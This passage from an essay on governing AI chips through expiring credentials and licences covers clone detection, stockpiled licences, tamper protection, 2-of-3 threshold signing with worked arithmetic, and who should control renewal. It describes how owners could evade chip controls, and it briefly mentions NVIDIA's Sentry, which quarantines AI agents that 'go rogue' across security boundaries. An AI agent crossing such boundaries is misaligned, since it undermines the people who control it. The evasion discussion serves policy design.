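Verifiers would also need to send N, M and c from every showing to a shared database. If a verifier reported late, it might release a model's keys to a copy before anyone noticed the repeat. The computation is less of an obstacle. Camenisch and colleagues count 35 exponentiations (the main unit of work in this kind of cryptography) for the holder at each showing, or 13 if n is 1.

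An honest chip can repeat an N by accident, for example if a fault resets its counter. Camenisch and colleagues therefore describe a version that allows a set number of repeats over a longer period, such as a year. Verifiers can link the repeated showings, but they learn the holder's identity only when the repeats exceed the limit. A cheat could use all the allowed repeats at the end of one year and again at the start of the next, so another version counts repeats over any run of consecutive epochs.

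If a dishonest verifier got a chip to reuse last week's epoch number, the chip could look as if it had been cloned and lose its anonymity. The chip should store the latest epoch it has used and reject any earlier one.

A further extension lets the issuer act before the credential expires. At enrolment, the chip gives the issuer an encrypted copy of s that the issuer cannot read. A repeated N reveals the decryption key. The issuer can then work out every N that the credential will produce, and verifiers can reject them all. Unlike the tracing powers in some group signature schemes, this one does not apply to chips that have never repeated a showing. But a repeat shows only that somebody used the secret too often, and the chip's owner may be the victim of a thief who copied it. In that case, tracing also exposes the honest chip's earlier showings.

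### Pseudonyms that last for one epoch

A cheaper method gives each chip a temporary pseudonym. Lueks, Alpár and colleagues, in *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers*, designed it for smart cards. In the notation used here, the chip sends:

K = s·J, where J = Hash(e, V)

V is the verifier's name, and the hash maps the epoch and the name to a point on the curve. The chip also proves that K contains the same secret as its credential. A secret used twice at one verifier in one epoch produces the same K both times. K changes in another epoch or at another verifier, and nobody without the secret can link the two values.

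Lueks and colleagues use K to look up revoked credentials quickly, but because K stays the same all week, it can also expose copied secrets. If a cloud company receives the same K from two distant data centres within a second, two machines probably share a secret. The company cannot tell which chip the secret came from, and neither can the issuer if it never saw s. The company can reject that K for the rest of the week, but the copies will have a new one on Monday.

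A verifier can link all of one chip's showings within an epoch, which weakens privacy. A customer who dealt with the same chip on Tuesday and Thursday would know it, whereas an ordinary BBS proof would hide this. Two different customers still could not compare records to tell whether they had dealt with the same chip.

Lueks and colleagues recommend epochs so short that a holder normally visits each verifier only once per epoch, but detecting copies requires longer ones. If epochs lasted an hour, copies used in different hours would never produce the same K. Weekly epochs would catch more copies, but would also make all of a chip's showings in the same week linkable.

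The chip must compute J itself, because a dishonest verifier could otherwise supply multiples of one point as if they were unrelated and use them to link the chip's showings across epochs. The extra work is small. Lueks and colleagues estimated that their method would add 0.39 seconds to a showing on a smart card, and a server is far faster than a smart card.

Fifty copies, each serving a different customer, would produce fifty unrelated pseudonyms. If the issuer left V out of the hash, all fifty would match, but verifiers that compared records could then track every honest chip for a week. Pseudonyms therefore suit a large cloud company that sees many chips, while the n-times method works better across many small verifiers.

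Neither method detects a thief who uses the extracted key on only one machine and keeps the original chip switched off. The issuer sees one renewal a week, and the verifiers see no unusual repetition. An inspector who asked to see the chip might discover the theft, but only if the owner could not produce the chip.

### Credentials hoarded before a refusal

An owner who expects to be refused renewal might collect as many credentials as possible beforehand. If credentials have fixed expiry dates, only those for future epochs are worth collecting, so an issuer can prevent almost all of this stockpiling by signing no more than one epoch ahead.

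Isolated data centres have a legitimate reason to want more advance credentials, but a smuggler can give the same reason. The issuer could reserve advance credentials for sites that inspectors have visited. If it later had to stop a chip at one of these sites, it could put the chip on a revocation list until the chip's last advance credential expired.

Operating licences that cover a set amount of work instead of a period of time are harder to control, because an unused licence does not expire. Four licences of the size in Petrie's example would let a chip run for about 27 days, and the owner could save them for the next year. The device and licence IDs in that design prevent copying and reuse but do not limit how many unused licences an owner can stockpile. Smaller licences would make each one less valuable to hoard, but the chip would need renewals more often.

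An owner could also have an approved chip present its credential to the verifier, then send the work to a chip that was refused renewal. Customers who send confidential data can prevent this by encrypting it with a key that only the chip that attested can use. This doesn't stop an owner from running its own workload on the refused chip, because that workload needs no such key.

### Physical tampering

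A chip that enforces its own operating licence can stop a private user, so that control is a target. O'Gara and colleagues list false meter readings and ways around the speed limit among the possible attacks, and neither requires forging a licence. Extracting the chip's secrets would not let anyone sign new licences, because the chip contains only the public key that checks them.

The protection a chip needs depends on its owner. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a three-level scale. At the lowest level, owners spend little on attacks and strongly want to avoid discovery. At the middle level, they will spend heavily but still want to keep the attack secret. At the top level, they will spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A smuggler's customer with a hidden cluster probably belongs near the top, because anyone who found the cluster would already have discovered the crime.

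Tamper-evident packaging deters owners who expect an inspection. Ansari argues, by analogy with international nuclear inspections, that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing AI hardware and that requiring tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. The argument is persuasive for data centres that governments have declared and opened to inspection, but a broken seal on a smuggled chip makes no difference if nobody ever inspects the chip.

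The chip would instead have to react to tampering by itself. One design encloses it in a fine electrical mesh and derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure each time the chip starts. Opening the enclosure changes those variations, so the chip can no longer derive the key, even if the attacker cut the power first. The chip must need this key to run, because if tampering destroyed only the device key, the chip could no longer renew its credential but would still work in private.

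Much of the research on such protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must let out a lot of heat without creating an opening for an attacker. False alarms are another problem. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 had one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have almost three a day, and permanently destroying a chip each time would be very expensive.

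The proposed designs also have different weak points. By Ansari's account, spreading thousands of off-switches across a chip provides redundancy but leaves them without a single protective boundary. A separate control processor is easier to enclose, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. Adapting the performance counters in existing chips would be cheapest and least secure, because firmware can access those counters, which were built for debugging. Ansari says hardware off-switches still need research and development.

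Tamper protection could still be useful if it made each chip slow to modify. If bypassing the limit took a technician one working day per chip, ten technicians would need about a year to convert 2,400 chips. That is about a third of the roughly three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for AI chips. A flaw that let the owner disable every limit with the same software would remove that delay. Modification on this scale is plausible, since O'Gara and colleagues cite 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres.

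### Which chips a refusal can stop

A physically modified chip may ignore its own limits, but it cannot change how a verifier checks a credential's expiry date. Refusing to renew the chip's attestation credential can therefore work where an operating licence fails. For an intact chip in private use, an operating licence can work where refusing the credential fails. The table assumes that the issuer has discovered the problem and refused renewal for every chip except the honest one.

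| Chip | If verifiers reject a lapsed chip | If a lapsed chip stops or slows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | An accidental lapse keeps it from attesting until it renews | An accidental lapse costs the owner some or all of its computing power until it renews |
| Diverted but intact | Works with customers who require a current credential, but not against private use | Works even in private, once the chip has used up its licences |
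| Key extracted | Works against every copy after the last credential expires, if the issuer knows which key leaked | Works on the original chip if its limits are intact, but not on copies in hardware without such limits |
| Physically modified | Works as for an intact chip, unless the owner also has a key that the issuer still trusts | Fails if the owner has bypassed the meter or off-switch |

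## Who should have the power to refuse renewal?

An issuer that controls renewal can cut off a chip by doing nothing, which is a dangerous power for a manufacturer or government to hold alone. Requiring several parties to sign each renewal reduces the danger if they are independent of one another. The right number of signatures depends on whether wrongful refusals or wrongful renewals would do more harm.

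### When silence is a refusal

With a revocation list, the authority must add an entry to exclude a chip, and the owner can dispute that entry. If the authority's servers fail, every chip that could already attest can still do so, unless verifiers require a fresh copy of the list.

When credentials expire, the issuer can revoke a chip by doing nothing. On the weekly schedule described earlier, every credential in the fleet would lapse within ten days if the issuer stopped signing. An owner who received no new credential could not tell whether the cause was a lost form, a software fault or a political decision. The issuer could also use delay to bargain, leaving a request unanswered until the owner accepted a new demand, without having to accuse the owner of anything.

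Exporters may like this default, because a chip loses its credential unless somebody vouches for it. But honest owners pay for the issuer's neglect.

### Manufacturer, government or independent body

NVIDIA could run renewals most easily, because it already keeps the device-key records and runs an attestation service. But it also has commercial reasons to refuse renewal to second-hand chips, which compete with its new ones, and to be lenient with its largest customers. CSET recommended an outside operator for location checks to avoid such conflicts of interest. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced a new post of chief compliance officer, reporting to the chief executive and the board. The post may make NVIDIA's controls stricter, but the company would still decide which chips to renew.

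A government has legal authority over exports and access to intelligence about smuggling, but its policy can change after a sale. In 2025 the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. A government that controlled renewal could apply a later policy change to chips that customers had already bought.

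An independent body would have fewer reasons to favour a company or punish a country, but it would depend on others for evidence. If an intelligence agency reported that a chip had been diverted but would not reveal how it knew, the body would have to either refuse renewal on the agency's word or keep renewing the chip's credential.

Petrie's embedded off-switches need somebody to authorise each chip's use. Petrie leaves open who that should be, but mentions domestic regulators and countries that have joined an international agreement. To protect the signing key, Petrie recommends a quorum, so that several independent parties must cooperate to use it.

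### How two of three members sign

In a 2-of-3 scheme, each of three members holds a share of the signing key, and any two can sign. The shares are points on a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and the line has a random slope of 4. Member 1 gets 7 + 4 = 11, member 2 gets 15 and member 3 gets 19. Any two points fix the line, so members 1 and 2 could recover the key:

2 × 11 − 15 = 7

One point alone could lie on a line through any key, so a single share reveals nothing. (Real shares are very large numbers in modular arithmetic, and members can create them jointly so that nobody ever holds the whole key.)

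The members should never actually recover the key, because whoever did the sum could then sign alone. In some signature schemes, the signature is just the key multiplied by a point, M, that encodes the message. Member 1 sends 11·M, member 2 sends 15·M, and anyone can combine them:

2·(11·M) − 15·M = 7·M

A BBS credential takes more work, because the issuer has to divide by x + r. The members can get round this with a shared random number, m, that none of them knows. They jointly compute w = m·(x + r) and reveal only w, which gives nothing away because m disguises it. Then:

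A = (m·B) ÷ w

If x is 7, r is 3 and m is 6, then w is 60. The correct credential is B ÷ 10, which equals 6·B ÷ 60. Each member multiplies B by its own share of m, and the results combine as before. The members must exchange extra messages to compute w, which should be manageable for a fleet that needs one renewal every six seconds.

Operating licences can avoid this arithmetic. A chip could contain three public keys and demand ordinary signatures from any two of them.

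The mathematics only ensures that two members take part. If one signs whatever the other forwards, the quorum provides no real check, so each member needs its own access to the evidence.

### How many signatures to require

Suppose each member has a 1% chance of failing to sign an honest chip's renewal, through error or an outage, and a 1% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year. If these events are independent, the risks are:

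| Signatures needed | Honest chip gets no renewal | Thief can sign renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |

When three members share the power to renew, requiring all three signatures lets any member stop the whole fleet by withdrawing, while requiring only one lets any careless or corrupt member renew a smuggled chip. Requiring two of the three is about 34 times safer than relying on a single issuer, for both risks.

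The quorum's weak assumption is that its members are independent. If all three rely on one ownership record, a mistake in that record will lead them all to refuse the same legitimate chip. If they all use the same signing hardware, one flaw may expose every key share. Members can also be subject to the same legal authority. In a quorum of NVIDIA, BIS and an outside auditor, a US legal order might bind both NVIDIA and BIS, and a foreign buyer could reasonably regard the quorum as under American control.

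In *Part III* of a series on chip governance, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. Those states would then all have to agree before anyone could disable a chip. This would protect buyers well, but it would defeat export control if the buyer's own government were one of those states, since it could license every smuggled chip.

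For exports, a better quorum might be the exporting government, an independent body and a regulator in the buyer's country, any two of which could renew a credential. Neither government could then renew or refuse alone. The exporting government may be unwilling to accept this, because it would have to persuade one other member before it could cut off a chip.

### Stolen and lost signing keys

Petrie considers two attacks on the issuer's key. A thief who copied it could sign unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie's remedies include special hardware for storing keys, strict control of physical access and encrypted backups in several places.

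Theft of a signing key does more lasting damage to operating licences than to attestation credentials. With attestation credentials, verifiers can switch to a new public key and legitimate chips can receive new credentials. But in Petrie's embedded design, the public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so nobody can replace it after manufacture. Petrie therefore suggests a different key for each batch of chips. If each key covered 10,000 chips, one theft would free only that batch. This defence is harder to use with anonymous credentials, because a verifier could tell the batches apart by their keys.

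If a 2-of-3 quorum loses one share, the other two members can still sign and can create a replacement. Losing two shares without backups makes the key unrecoverable. But each backup is another copy that could be stolen, and keeping all three in one vault would let anyone with access to it sign alone.

Members can also refresh their shares by adding a random line through zero. If that line has a slope of 3, the shares 11, 15 and 19 become 14, 21 and 28. The key is still 7, because 2 × 14 − 21 = 7. A thief who stole member 1's old share and later stole member 2's new one would get 2 × 11 − 21 = 1, which is not the key.

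### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

The best-known objection to remote shut-off is NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published in August 2025. Reber argues that a built-in control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and points out that NVIDIA's GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access undermined public confidence.

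The parking-brake comparison fits an operating licence but not an attestation credential. A chip without a credential is more like a car with an expired inspection certificate, which some garages turn away. The Clipper comparison fits less well, because someone who stole the keys held for the government could read private messages, whereas a key that signs licences gives no access to the data on a chip.

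Reber's argument about the single point of failure is stronger. A quorum and separate batch keys make one theft less damaging, but a fault in software that all the members share could still stop an entire fleet. Limiting the scheme to data-centre AI chips would at least keep it out of cars and scanners. Aarne and Petrie likewise want enforcement only on specialised AI chips, never on personal devices.

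Reber does not object to monitoring software that customers know about and agree to. Fleet Intelligence was largely opt-in until NVIDIA made it compulsory for overseas neoclouds in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The new rule does not contradict Reber's argument, because monitoring is not a kill switch. But a customer who must accept monitoring to get chips has less choice than the argument implies.

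In September 2026 NVIDIA also introduced Sentry, which the press called a kill switch. Lacsina reports in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* that Sentry can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds if it crosses a security boundary. Sentry targets misbehaving software, so it has little bearing on whether an exporter should be able to disable a customer's GPU.

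### China's inquiry into the H20

Shortly before Reber's post, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20 contained backdoors. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could report their location and shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied it. The company was also under pressure from the US. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* relays a report that Reber's post seemed aimed at US lawmakers, whose Chip Security Act left open the possibility of kill switches later.

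The Chinese inquiry suggests how a foreign government might react to a real shut-off, though it is not evidence that the H20 had one. If chips needed renewal, NVIDIA could no longer say that nobody outside the buyer's country had the power to disable them, and some buyers might choose another supplier even if the issuer never misused that power.

An exporter could reduce this fear by using only attestation credentials, because the buyer's chips would keep running even if the exporter refused renewal for political reasons. It could also give the buyer's regulator a place in the quorum. Neither step would satisfy a government that rejects any foreign role in its computing, and an exporter that wants to stop private use cannot rely on attestation credentials alone.

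### Renewable licences in international agreements

Some researchers want renewable licences to support treaties between rival states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "pause button" for large-scale AI training. Each chip would have a computing quota that a national regulator or treaty body would renew. Renewals could be automatic in normal times. To impose a halt, the authority would stop granting renewals, and the chips would use up their remaining quotas.

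*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* identifies forged licences as a key risk and rates the version that uses existing firmware as easy to introduce but weak against tampering. The plan also requires all participants to trust one authority with the power to stop their chips. If that authority refused renewal, chips would stop gradually, because idle chips and hoarded licences last longer. Unless it kept renewing chips used for ordinary work, a hospital's diagnostic model would stop along with the training runs.

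*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design meant to reduce the need for trust. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip's work and can limit it. Anyone could audit the design, and licences could require signatures from all or most of a group of governments.

Rival states would still have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every device could contain two processors, one supplied by each bloc, and lock if the processors disagreed. They advise against letting one bloc alone design the processor for the other's chips, because that bloc could hide a flaw in the licence system and use it to restrict those chips. They also propose testing a random one in every thousand finished devices. If a batch contained 1,000 sabotaged devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of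 them.

Licences could help states check a claim that chips have been lost. If a country reports that 5,000 chips disappeared in transit, other states may suspect that the chips are in a secret data centre. If the chips cannot run without licences, proof that nobody has issued any for them would show that the chips are not running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that this kind of negative proof is technically difficult.

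Expiry also creates a bargaining problem between states. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, the rules inside the chips expire after a period such as three months, and every major state must sign a new set. If this were the only way to keep the chips running, one state could threaten to let them all lock by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore allow a smaller group, such as a majority, to extend the existing rules. With only three major states, though, two could still combine against the third.

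States might prefer weighted votes, with k of n votes needed to approve a change. A state can then block a change alone only if it holds at least n − k + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, but that would leave the others with exactly the k votes they need.)

Aarne and Petrie also ask when a state would gain by breaking an agreement. They set the value of keeping it at 1. Let V be the value of winning an AI race, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and p the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. Breaking it pays only if:

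V × (1 − d) × p > 1

If V is 1.5 and d is 10%, p must exceed about 74%. Rules enforced inside chips could raise p, because a state that had secretly bypassed them would be racing against rivals whose chips were still bound by them. If that state could also withhold renewals, it could shut down its rivals' chips. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements that only verify what chips do would probably be more stable.

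*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that well-resourced states will try to cheat and that there is strong political will for cooperation. Where the technology is not ready, the paper relies on physical inspections, which could begin immediately if states let inspectors in. An exporter dealing with an unwilling foreign government cannot count on that cooperation.

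### Safeguards for owners

A renewal authority would need rules that limit its power over ordinary owners. Some of those below come from published proposals, and the rest are inferences from the way expiry works:

| Safeguard | Basis |
|---|---|
| Published grounds for refusal | Inference |
| Signed notice of each refusal, with reasons | Inference |
| Appeal to somebody outside the issuer | Inference |
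| A record of licences issued that others can check | *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*; extending it to refusals is an inference |
| Backup signing keys in several places | Petrie |
| Wider agreement for new conditions than for routine renewals | Aarne and Petrie, for rules inside chips; applying it to export terms is an inference |

The 24-hour deadline in the European wallet rules is a precedent for notice. An appeal is harder to fit in, because on the weekly schedule an owner refused on Friday morning has only until midnight on Sunday, and few tribunals could hear a case over a weekend. The issuer could keep renewing a disputed chip for up to 30 days while an outside reviewer decided. If investigators had taken a year to trace the chip, this would lengthen its time in use by about 8%. If a key were stolen, the issuer would need to refuse renewal first and allow an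 appeal afterwards.

Notice does not help an owner whose request goes unanswered. To cover that case, the issuer could prepare the following week's published updates early and deposit them with an independent trustee. The trustee would release each update on Friday unless the issuer had sent a signed refusal for that chip. A chip would then stay valid if the issuer did nothing, as it does with a revocation list, but only for as many weeks as the issuer had prepared. This would not work for operating licences issued in response to a fresh random number from the chip, because nobody can sign those in advance.

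A log is useful only if the issuer cannot sign without leaving an entry. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a protected device that numbers everything it signs. If a log went from signature 5,000 to 5,002, the other members would know that one was missing. Public entries should not identify chips, or competitors could use the log to measure one another's fleets. Each owner should still be able to find the entries for its own chips.

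Renewal conditions need limits because an issuer could otherwise change the terms of sale every week. It might start by asking for current firmware and later demand customer lists or a ban on certain models. Following Aarne and Petrie's approach to chip rules, two of three members could renew a credential on existing terms, while adding a condition would require all three. Owners could also get 90 days to comply with any new condition.

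Aarne and Petrie discuss a stronger limit, under which rules could only become more permissive over time. Owners would then know the worst terms they could face, but the issuer could not require a fix for a newly discovered security flaw. An exception for security updates would allow such fixes, but an issuer could present almost any new demand as a security measure. The quorum, or a reviewer that the issuer does not control, would have to decide which updates qualified.
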